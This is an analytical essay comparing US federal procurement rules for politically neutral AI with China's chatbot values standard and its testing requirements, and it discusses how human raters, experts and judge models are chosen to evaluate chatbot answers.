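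An agency may ask the vendor for more information if its planned use calls for it, and Vought suggested that chatbots serving the public might. This information includes system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations, such as testing with pairs of prompts on political topics. He also noted that neutrality will probably matter less than truth-seeking in some tools, such as one that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

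An agency has to get "sufficient information from the vendor" to decide whether the model complies, but the memorandum sets no common test or pass mark and names no independent evaluator. In practice, the vendor chooses the questions, judges the answers and writes up the results, and an official decides whether the write-up is good enough. Vought acknowledged that some vendors can't supply much because they resell a model that another company trained, and told agencies to take this into account.

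The memorandum also does not match the order's exception, which depends on what the end user can readily find out. Most of the documents in the memorandum go to the agency, so a visitor who asks about voter ID on a public website may never see the system prompt an official approved.

The memorandum lapses in December 2027, two years after its date, unless OMB's director decides otherwise, but the order has no expiry date. If a later director lets the memorandum lapse, agencies will still have to buy only models that follow the principles, but they will no longer have OMB's instructions on how to tell which models do.

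### One department fills the gap

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. The contract clause that the Department of Energy issued that May shows how much OMB had left open. The department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) defines a neutral system as one that "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, meaning when the user hasn't explicitly asked for a particular perspective.

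The order's ban on encoding concerns what developers intend, but the department's rule also covers what the system does, so an unintended slant can break it. The contractor must run documented bias tests, update them periodically and check every year that the system still complies.

The requirements can conflict. A default answer must not "disadvantage" any viewpoint, yet an accurate count of impersonation cases disadvantages the view that impersonation is common. The clause also requires truth-seeking, and a sensible contracting officer would presumably accept the count, but the text doesn't rank the two duties. The tests must cover demographic bias as well as ideological bias, so a developer who corrects a demographic skew may worry that somebody will call the correction DEI.

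It is even unclear who writes the tests, because the contractor must use "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which assigns the job to both sides. The department also excluded its management and operating contracts, under which contractors run its national laboratories, because it hadn't worked out how to apply the policy to research.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

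The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that the rest of the government can buy from, so a clause it writes can apply to vendors across many agencies. Its AI clause is GSAR 552.239-7001 (GSAR is GSA's own acquisition regulation). Most of the clause concerns government data, and only a small part covers neutrality.

GSA published the first draft on March 6, 2026. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, this was soon after federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology, following the company's dispute with the Defense Department over how the department could use its model. The draft also covered how the government could use AI. It would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and required that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the vendor's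 discretionary policies. A chatbot that declined to discuss voter ID under its developer's election policy might have broken that rule, regardless of what the neutrality principle required.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) treated the principles differently from OMB's memorandum in three ways. It restored the example, worded as "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". It left out the exception for judgements that the user prompts or can readily find. As a result, a vendor could apparently no longer comply by publishing its system prompt, an option the order had told OMB to allow. It also softened the duty by asking only for "commercial efforts" to follow the principles.

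The draft would also have let the government act as evaluator, running automated assessments "at any time using its own benchmarks" to look for bias, untruthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. GSA would not have had to disclose the test data or methods. Secrecy can be useful, since a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass them. But a vendor that failed might not have learned what standard it had failed, and the public couldn't have checked whether the questions favoured one party.

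The June 17 revision was narrower in most respects. It covered only language models that process government data, and GSA dropped the reference to DEI. Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' analyses, reports that GSA also agreed to give contractors enough information to understand a finding of non-compliance. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments until August 3, and the agency held a listening session in July.

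On neutrality, though, the June draft was stricter. According to a later comparison by Mondaq (2026), it required that a model be truthful and nonpartisan, where the March draft had asked for efforts to make it so. The June draft also expressly banned introducing partisan or ideological bias through training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents, system prompts or other configuration. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, note that the clause's requirements had to pass down the whole supply chain, to developers and operators who might have no contract with the government.

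GSA issued the final text on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. It dropped most of the "unbiased" language, including the requirement that the model be a neutral, nonpartisan tool and the ban on embedding partisan judgements. The wording quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* requires the contractor only to make "reasonable efforts", when building and setting up the model, to have it answer requests for facts or analysis and put "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first. The model must still acknowledge uncertainty.

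Yet GSA kept the government's right to assess a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". This fits poorly with the rest of the clause, in which the contractor promises to make efforts towards accuracy but doesn't promise to avoid unsolicited ideological content. The clause doesn't define that term either.

The word "unsolicited" probably serves the same purpose as the order's exception for prompted judgements, since a user who asks for a speech has solicited its ideology. It is less helpful for the sample reply on voter ID. If a visitor asks only which documents to bring to the polls and the chatbot adds that impersonation is very rare, the addition is unsolicited, but whether it is ideological depends on which official reads it.

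### Who objected, and what changed

The case for the principles comes largely from the administration, which argued in the order that the government has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideological agendas. This argument has some merit, because an agency's chatbot speaks for the government, and a citizen who needs the agency's service can't choose a different chatbot.

Vendors mostly argued that they couldn't carry out the requirement. BSA, a software trade group, called implementing the principles "infeasible" in its comments on the revised draft. It wanted GSA to limit the clause to companies that develop language models, because service providers would probably be unable to comply. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections to the June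 draft, particularly over the principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed several of the June revisions but called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable. These developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to use, and may have no dealings with the vendors that sell the models to agencies.

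Civil-liberties groups were more worried about political pressure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) told GSA in a joint letter that the principles were a key concern. These groups thought the requirement was dangerous and wanted it removed, as did the companies that thought it was impractical.

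Several edits track particular complaints:

- Nvidia had argued that obligations should follow the data rather than whoever made the model. In the final text, the duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data.
- Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a test for what information about government use needs protection. GSA adopted a definition much like it.
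- Contractors no longer have to pass rules on foreign control down to fully open models. Open-weight models didn't get the same exemption, so PSC's complaint was only partly met by the narrower duties on subcontractors.

It is harder to say which objection led GSA to remove the principles. FedScoop reports that the agency doesn't expect to publish a line-by-line account of its changes. A spokesperson mentioned clearer definitions, fewer duplicated burdens and "commercial workability", which sounds closer to the vendors' argument than to the civil-liberties groups'. But GSA answers to the president who signed the order, so it would have reason to explain the changes that way whichever objection persuaded it.

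FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'* reported mostly relieved reactions. Its title is Tillipman's response to the removal, and she thought the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT expected the reduced version to do much less harm, but he warned that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret "objectivity" broadly and pressure a vendor. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements and some remaining obstacles for technology companies.

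Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, objected to the part that GSA had kept. She supported testing for bias, which she called a significant problem in many models, but said she didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared that officials could use the phrase to label content ideological and then refuse to work with the vendor. She proposed a requirement that contractors and "the relatively educated public" can understand.

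GSA cut the list of principles, but a contractor must still supply documents and testing methods connected with them on request. A reader has to go back to the order to see what the principles are. The order also still requires agencies to put them into every contract for a language model, and it isn't obvious that a promise of reasonable efforts towards accuracy does so. An agency buying through GSA could reasonably decide that it needs to add a clause, and the vendor would then face the language that GSA had just removed.

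GSA's text may change again. The agency issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking, and has promised another round of public comment. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts in the meantime. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA plans to add it to its main schedule of contracts on November 6.

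### The Defense Department keeps the principles

The Defense Department, which the administration has renamed the Department of War, took the opposite approach. Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth called for "objectively truthful AI capabilities" in a speech on January 12, 2026. The department's strategy gave its chief digital and AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for model objectivity and directed it to make them a primary procurement criterion. A critic quoted in R Street's *Tech leader* called the deadline unrealistic "for such a fundamentally difficult challenge".

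In October the department issued contract templates in three attachments: a guide to choosing which documents to require, standard wording for solicitations, and provisions for the contract itself. MeriTalk's account of the templates describes documents and contract terms but no benchmark. The templates include both of the order's principles, which GSA had cut from its own clause weeks earlier.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote most of the documents. Contractors may have to supply a use policy, model or system documentation, resources for users and a way to report outputs that appear to violate the principles. For riskier uses, officials may also ask about training, evaluations, content moderation and other controls. The guidance also covers subcontractors that help provide the AI, and there is a formal procedure for disputed outputs.

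John Tenaglia, who signed the guidance, wrote that compliance with the order and OMB's memorandum is mandatory. But he let parts of the department tailor the wording to the complexity and risk of each purchase, including the documents they ask for and how they enforce the terms. Contracting officers must therefore include the principles, but they have considerable freedom to decide what counts as evidence of compliance.

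A company selling the same model across the government could now face all of the current texts in the table below, along with whatever other agencies have written.

| Text | What it requires on neutrality | How the government checks |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of "dogmas such as DEI"; no intentional encoding, with an exception | Procedures that each agency adopts |
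| M-26-04, December 2025 | The same, without the example | Documents from the vendor |
| Energy Department, May 2026 | Default answers that favour no party, ideology or viewpoint | Contractor's tests, repeated yearly |
| GSA, September 2026 | No direct duty; reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity | Its own automated assessments, if it chooses |
| Defense Department, October 2026 | Both principles | Documents from the vendor, which officials may tailor |

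### The drafter's choices

A rule that bans only intentional slant holds a vendor responsible only for what it chose to do. This seems fair when a model's output varies by chance and nobody fully controls what it learns from its training data. It also protects true answers that happen to hurt one party. But intent is hard to prove, because an official would need internal instructions or training records to show what a developer meant to do. A careless developer with a badly slanted model could also pass.

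The main attraction of the Energy Department's approach is that outsiders can check behaviour without knowing anyone's motives. But the drafter must then choose a baseline to compare the behaviour with. GSA's "reasonable efforts" standard avoids some of this difficulty because officials judge the contractor's work instead of its motives or results. That is easier for a vendor to promise, though two officials could easily disagree about how much effort is reasonable.

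Requiring disclosure spares officials from deciding what neutrality is. They can ask for the system prompt and the test results and let readers judge. This approach suits an administration that says it wants to leave vendors latitude, and many of the documents already exist. The value of disclosure depends on who reads them. A procurement specialist may be able to tell that a bias test covers only ten topics, but the visitor asking about voter ID will see only the answer. Protecting that visitor requires somebody to examine the answers, and a requirement for results at least ensures that.

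If the rule named one test, every vendor would know what it had to pass, and the public would have something definite to criticise. But whoever wrote the test would have a great deal of power over models that the whole government uses, and a new administration could rewrite it. Leaving the test to each agency spreads that power and lets the agency fit the questions to the job, which makes sense because a cybersecurity tool has little in common with a public chatbot. However, a vendor may then face conflicting demands, and an official who dislikes a particular answer has more room to call it biased.

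Agencies can combine the two, because OMB's memorandum doesn't restrict those that develop tests for general use. One agency could publish the scoring rules and some sample questions, keep the live questions private so that developers can't train on them, and release those questions once they are retired. Other agencies could add questions for their own work. Vendors would know the standard before signing, and both parties could check the retired questions for slant.

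## Naming the required values openly: China's rules for chatbots

The Chinese government names the values chatbots must uphold, rather than asking them to be neutral. A national standard specifies how companies should test for those values, including the number of questions and the pass mark.

### The 2023 Measures and the filing

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and six other state bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires providers and users of these services to adhere to "the core socialist values", an official list of twelve ideals that includes democracy, freedom, patriotism and friendship. It also forbids inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The Measures don't cover AI that a company doesn't offer to the public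 in China.

The first draft, from April 2023, was harsher. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, it would have put every model through a government safety review and threatened fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The final version dropped the fines and limited the review to services for the public. It also asked companies to take effective measures towards the goals, whereas the draft had expected them to meet those goals in every case.

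Companies go through this review before launch. tportal's *Kineski AI chatbotovi izbjegavaju politička pitanja, mijenjaju temu ili ponavljaju službene stavove* reports that a company whose system could mobilise the public must pass a security check and file its algorithms with the CAC. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

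### What counts as a violation

The Measures don't explain how to tell whether an answer upholds socialist values. Companies can find that guidance in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The regulator classes the standard as recommended, but it was written to support the filing process, so a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it. The American centre that translated the standard thinks it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts, given the fast pace of competition among its AI companies.

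The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is headed as content that violates the core socialist values, and has eight items:

- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system;
- endangering national security and interests, or harming the national image;
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability;
- promoting terrorism or extremism;
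- promoting ethnic hatred;
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography;
- spreading false and harmful information;
- anything else that laws and regulations prohibit.

The drafters turned a list of ideals into a list of prohibitions, which are much easier to test. Nothing here requires a chatbot to speak up for democracy or friendship. The other groups cover nine kinds of discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Most of these prohibitions would be uncontroversial in other countries.

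### The test, step by step

The company writes three banks of questions, in every language its service supports, and updates them at least once a month. It also writes the procedures for deciding whether an answer contains a risk. It then draws random samples from each bank, puts the questions to the model and counts the results.

| Question bank | Minimum size | What it must cover | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
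|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky content | 2,000 | All 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the rest | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Must refuse | 500 | The 17 political and discrimination risks, with at least 20 questions on each | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
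| Must not refuse | 500 | China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, plus gender, age, occupation and health | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

The software check uses a classification model or a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which the company updates weekly. The 90 percent mark is in the body of the standard. The refusal percentages appear only in an appendix of reference methods, but they are based on a rule in the body. Under that rule, a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others.

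The pass marks are easier to meet than they look because the company pools its results across all the risks. If a bank has 2,000 questions and only 50 concern separatism, a model could fail all 50, answer the rest perfectly and score 97.5 percent. In a bank of 500 questions that the model should refuse, it could answer all 20 about separatism, refuse the rest and score 96 percent. A regulator who noticed would presumably reject the filing even though the model had met the pass marks.

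The third bank has more effect on what users read. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether China is a democracy. The question concerns China's system, so a refusal counts against the model, and so does an answer that harms the national image. The safest reply uses official language. A developer that followed the standard closely would therefore train its model to give approved answers to political questions rather than refuse them.

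Companies mainly do the assessment themselves. The standard applies to service providers, though regulators and third-party evaluators may also use it as a reference. The company must train and examine its raters, including on the relevant law, and at least one reviewer must approve every piece of safety data the raters label. American vendors also report on their own tests under OMB's memorandum, but Chinese companies follow fixed categories and numbers.

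### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to language models in Chinese and English. According to Forsal's *Chińskie vs. zachodnie AI*, they compared four Chinese models with five Western ones and took their topics from events censored on social media, human-rights reports and entries blocked in the Chinese Wikipedia. The Chinese models refused 30 to 60 percent of the time and the Western ones at most 3 percent, according to CEIAS. Some answers were also false, including one that called Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in custody, a Japanese scientist.

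The size of the gap depends heavily on the questions asked. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals on a wider range of subjects from July to September 2025, and DeepSeek's refusal rate was only 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese. The refusals clustered on sensitive Chinese topics such as the political persecution of intellectuals.

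Counting refusals also misses evasive answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that 23 percent of answers to political requests in Chinese deflected the user, for example towards official channels, or hedged so much that they gave little help, compared with 2 percent in English. The standard's limit on refusals would encourage roughly this behaviour, though developers may have other reasons for it. Months before the standard took effect, China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) had found DeepSeek's R1-0528 giving template answers in the style of state media.

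Chinese models differ considerably from one another. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) used 50 claims that are critical of China but factually grounded, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of harmless requests but only 18 percent of requests involving the critical claims. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, and it answered "Yes" and described the documentation.

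It is harder to say how much of this is due to the rules. Pan and Xu found that the gap narrows on less sensitive questions, so a general difference in quality can't explain it all. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) also gives direct evidence of filtering. It reports that when DeepSeek was sent 646 sensitive topics, some requests returned an error message about risky content instead of an answer. A model doesn't learn to do that from its training data, so someone at the company must have installed a filter.

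*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that DeepSeek-R1 diverged from a set of mostly Western models on 100 questions about China, but that a copy hosted by Amazon did not. Neither copy diverged on US politics. This suggests that DeepSeek's own service applies much of the control, although other tests have found state-aligned answers in copies that researchers ran themselves.

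Training data is the main rival explanation. Osmonbekov's *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (2026) reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, also give more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI* says the researchers attribute this to the large share of online Chinese text that state-run outlets produce. A Chinese developer that never read the Measures would probably still build a model with some of the same slant. Models can also differ politically without a state rule. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found marked differences even among the American ones.

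Pan and Xu warn that they haven't shown a causal link between regulation and censorship. Even a deliberate filter might come from China's older censorship laws or from a company's caution. Comparing a model's answers just before and after its filing, or the versions one company sells at home and abroad, would give better evidence of the effect of the AI rules specifically.

### The US government tests for Chinese narratives

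The US government has run nearly the reverse of China's test by evaluating another state's models for that state's ideology. In 2025, the Trump administration directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate leading Chinese models, including for alignment with state narratives, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*.

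NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published that September, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Its main political finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models did. The underlying rates are less dramatic. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports rates of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models. CAISI ran the models on its own machines, so DeepSeek's online filters can't have produced the result.

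NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December, tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It defines a "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model's answer to a question aligns with. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded the questions and the list of narratives since September, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

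The NIST announcement says that CAISI built its private benchmarks with universities and other federal agencies, but not which of them wrote the political questions or who decided that a narrative was misleading. Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) describes a government memo from that summer, which said the State and Commerce Departments were scoring Chinese models with a standard set of questions in English and Chinese. If CAISI's questions grew out of that work, the State Department helped write a test for a rival country's models.

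The authorship matters because a talking point can be true. China's government often points out how many people have left poverty, and a model that agrees is aligned with a CCP talking point and also correct. The September announcement counted only inaccurate and misleading narratives, so someone had to judge accuracy, whereas the December definition mentions only talking points. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the first results as proof that "American AI dominates". That doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a good reason to make the questions and answer key public.

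Private testers face the same problem. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all six Chinese models failed its ten-question test on Taiwan's sovereignty. Governments dispute Taiwan's status, so whoever wrote the answer key had to take a side. Ozerov at least states his perspective, since his definition of a "pro-China lean" includes describing the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective".

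### Named values or neutrality

A rule that names the required values can be easier to test than one that requires neutrality. If a US agency copied China's design for the voter-ID question, it would write "answers must support photo ID", and any rater could tell whether an answer complied. However, the Chinese standard is precise mostly in its numerical requirements. "Harming the national image" is about as vague as "ideological dogma", and each company decides for itself what content counts as harming it.

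Naming a value also lets people argue about it directly. A critic of China's rules can say that national image is a bad reason to withhold facts, whereas a critic of a neutrality rule must first show that the rule isn't neutral. But people need to be free to make the argument. A Chinese user who attacks the socialist system may be producing the kind of content that the standard requires chatbots to avoid. In the United States, GSA cut most of its neutrality language after companies and civil-liberties groups criticised it in public.

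A government that demands neutrality claims more than one that openly names its required values, because it presents the required answer as favouring nobody. Officials can then treat anyone who objects as a partisan, and their own baseline goes unnoticed. But critics can also hold the government to that claim. If a US agency accepts a speech for photo ID and rejects an equally good one against it, the agency has broken its own rule, whereas a state that has openly committed itself to one ideology is being consistent when it favours that ideology.

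The neutrality rules also disclose less about who set the standard. The Chinese document names more than 80 individual drafters and their organisations, including Baidu, Alibaba's cloud company, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so readers can see that the police and the regulated companies both helped write it. OMB's memorandum names only the official who signed it, and GSA's March draft allowed for secret test data. China's openness is limited too. The standard doesn't require companies to publish their question banks, and users probably can't find out who decided that a particular answer contained one of the 31 listed risks.

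## Choosing the evaluators

Under both the American and the Chinese rules, companies choose most of the people and models that judge a chatbot's answers. Who they should choose depends on what they want the evaluators to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles, called extension, evidence and authority, and a rater who is ideal for one can be useless for another.

### Extension, evidence and authority

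Evaluators in the extension role stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every answer themselves. Given two draft answers about voter ID, an evaluator should pick the one the designers would have picked. Designers who disagree with a verdict can overrule it, because the evaluator was only trying to predict their choice.

Evaluators in the evidence role know something the designers don't. It may be a fact, such as how many impersonation cases researchers have found, or a public attitude, such as whether people find the phrase "very rare" slanted. When these evaluators disagree with the designers, the designers have a reason to change their minds.

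Evaluators in the authority role have a right to settle the question because of whom they represent. Coyne likens them to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions the designers should follow even when they disagree. He argues that a panel can have this authority only if it is a random or representative sample of the population, and that the designers probably also have to consent to it. But a company can withdraw its consent. Coyne answers a similar worry by pointing out that governments create independent agencies to supervise themselves, but raters have only a contract, without the statute that usually protects such an agency.

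| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask about a voter-ID answer | How to check the raters | How to combine verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Which draft best fits our policy?" | Agreement with the designers | A majority is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | "Given what you know, is this count accurate?" | Agreement with one another | A majority is usually enough |
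| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | "Would most people find this slanted?" | Not by agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the agency's chatbot be able to say this?" | Not by agreement | Majority rule is a starting point |

Agreement among raters is a sensible check when a question has one right answer. If three raters each have a 70 percent chance of being right about a fact, and they make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right 78 percent of the time. The gain disappears if they all trust the same faulty source. But when developers want to know what a divided public thinks, disagreement among the raters is part of the result, and developers who treat it as an error will not be measuring what the public thinks.

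Coyne would choose the evaluator's role by asking what could make a verdict correct. The voter-ID question then needs several kinds of evaluator. People who know the research should check the impersonation count, and a representative sample can report whether the wording seems slanted. A panel with authority would decide how the chatbot handles the merits of ID laws. Coyne would leave tone to the developer, because the developer owns the product and has a reputation to protect. That argument is weaker when the chatbot represents a public agency.

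Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate ratings for separate qualities. *Safe RLHF* (2023) offers some support. Raters agreed 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave one overall preference. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh accuracy against balance, and Coyne accepts that this raises the question of roles again.

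### Mixtures that defeat themselves

A developer might recruit a panel that mirrors the public and then remove raters who disagree with its researchers. Suppose it recruits 100 raters, 50 from each of two parties, and tests them on 20 answers that the researchers have already judged. Twelve have nothing to do with politics, and every rater agrees with the researchers on those. On the eight political answers, each supporter of party A agrees with the researchers on six, for a total score of 90 percent, and each supporter of party B agrees on two, for a total of 70 percent. If the cutoff is 75 percent, the developer removes every supporter of party B but can still truthfully say that it recruited a representative panel.

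Coyne calls it flatly inconsistent to treat the panel as both an authority and an extension of the designers, because its authority depended on its independence from them. Training the panel with the designers' worked examples can undermine that independence too, even if no one is removed. The public may also be misled about who is responsible. If the chatbot's answers turn out to be slanted, the company can blame its panel, although its own researchers decided who stayed on it. One safer way to remove careless raters is to show people the same pairs of answers twice and drop those who often contradict themselves.

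Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because a rater can't follow both the designers and the facts when the two differ. They don't conflict if the designers only want to know the facts, or what the public thinks, and will accept whatever the raters report. Authority and evidence combine more easily. Coyne uses the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, in which people have reason to accept a verdict partly because it tends to be right and partly because the court chose the jurors at random.

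### Crowd raters

Two papers from 2022 show how differently developers can recruit raters for the same kind of job, though the companies may have changed their practices since.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Candidates marked which texts were sensitive, a category that included political texts, and ranked answers by quality. The researchers did the same tasks and looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75 percent of the time on each. They also scored the candidates' own replies to sensitive prompts and asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. The researchers did not apply the cutoffs strictly, and their final choice was subjective.

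OpenAI's researchers wrote that their raters were clearly not representative of the people who would use their models. Screening the raters doesn't seem to have made them more uniform. Those who passed the screening test agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, while a separate group who had never taken it agreed 77.3 percent of the time. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a further step, in which researchers pick out the raters who agree with them most as "super raters".

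*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic selected raters mainly by the quality of their conversations with the model, rather than filtering in this way. The researchers largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. When the researchers later compared their verdicts with the raters', the two groups agreed only about 63 percent of the time. Coyne classes this as the evidence role.

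However, roughly 20 people had produced about 80 percent of the data when the researchers went looking for good raters. Choosing people who write well probably favours the educated, whose politics may differ from other people's. The raters' preferences were also weak evidence about facts. They often preferred answers containing links that didn't work, and people who don't click a link are unlikely to check a count of impersonation cases.

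Neither pool of raters would suit a neutrality rule for American voters. OpenAI's raters would tend to reproduce the researchers' idea of balance, and only 17 percent of those who answered a survey about their backgrounds were American. Anthropic's raters were mostly based in the United States, but a couple of dozen fluent writers can't represent the country's voters.

The raters' instructions also shape the result. OpenAI told its raters to reward humility about what a model can know, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with clear answers. An agency that told raters to reward balance could get false balance in the same way. OpenAI also told raters that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the premise instead of calling the matter unclear. That instruction was right, and it also shows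 how a researcher can settle a case for every rater with one line.

A developer should also avoid using the same raters to train and test a model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) calls this "perilous", because a good score would show only that the model had learned to satisfy those raters. The test would miss any political blind spot they shared.

### Experts

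Forum AI, which builds evaluations of AI systems, uses experts instead of a crowd. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher et al., 2026) describes how it judges chatbots' answers about news and politics. Senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders define the standards and settle hard cases. Specialists, such as an investigative journalist with decades on one beat, apply the standards to individual answers. Forum AI treats the specialists' verdicts as correct, or "gold labels", and its engineers adjust a judge model's instructions until the model's verdicts come close to them.

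Forum AI says in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that it looked for experts whose work regularly exposes their conclusions to challenge. It gave candidates practice cases, some deliberately ambiguous, to test how carefully they reasoned rather than whether they reached its own answers. That is a better screen than agreement, though someone at Forum AI still had to judge whose reasoning was careful. Its advisory board for news is bipartisan and its panels are supposed to span the relevant viewpoints, but neither paper breaks the experts down by party.

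The experts agreed well on neutrality. On answers held back for testing, they reached 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They reached only 0.39 on whether factual claims were true. They had a flowchart to follow for neutrality, whereas for facts they mostly disagreed about how strictly to apply the rule, such as whether the evidence supported a claim about what "most states" say. High agreement can therefore mean that the rule is precise, even if it is a bad one, since a flowchart that failed every answer critical of photo ID would also produce high agreement.

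Expert labels can also be wrong. A senior fact-checker reviewed over 200 claims that experts had labelled true and the judge model had labelled false. In about 60 percent of them, the judge model was right or the claim was ambiguous in some identifiable way.

The case for experts is weaker on neutrality than on questions where they can find out whether they were right. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition is reliable when a field has regular patterns and experts get feedback on their judgements. Doctors often learn whether a diagnosis was right, and editors may learn that a source was unreliable, but nobody gets comparable feedback on whether an article on voter ID was neutral. So on neutrality, the senior experts mostly set a standard, which the specialists and the judge model extend.

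Wilde and colleagues admit that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere, and Forum AI says it doesn't yet know whether an equally qualified panel would produce different gold labels. Forum AI could test this by having a second panel write its own standards and label the same answers. When Forum AI's experts disagree deeply, a larger group decides, by vote if necessary.

### Judge models

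A developer can rate far more answers with a judge model than with people, but it has to choose the model and what to compare it with. Forum AI argues that even a capable model needs expert guidance. In one comparison, its guided judge matched the experts on which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, while a judge that Claude built without guidance scored 0.03. (Kappa, like alpha, measures agreement beyond chance.) The comparison favours the guided judge, because both judges were scored against the experts' verdicts and the unguided one was given none of them. It also covered the quality of sources, not political slant.

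The company that made the judge model can also affect the result. NewsBench's neutrality judge runs on Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Opus 4.7 is one of the four models it scores. Claude passed 82.2 percent of the time, second to Gemini's 83.0. Forum AI picked each judge partly by how well it matched the experts on answers from several companies' models, which gives some protection against bias. But a model might still give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, and scoring the same answers with another company's model would help to show whether this one did.

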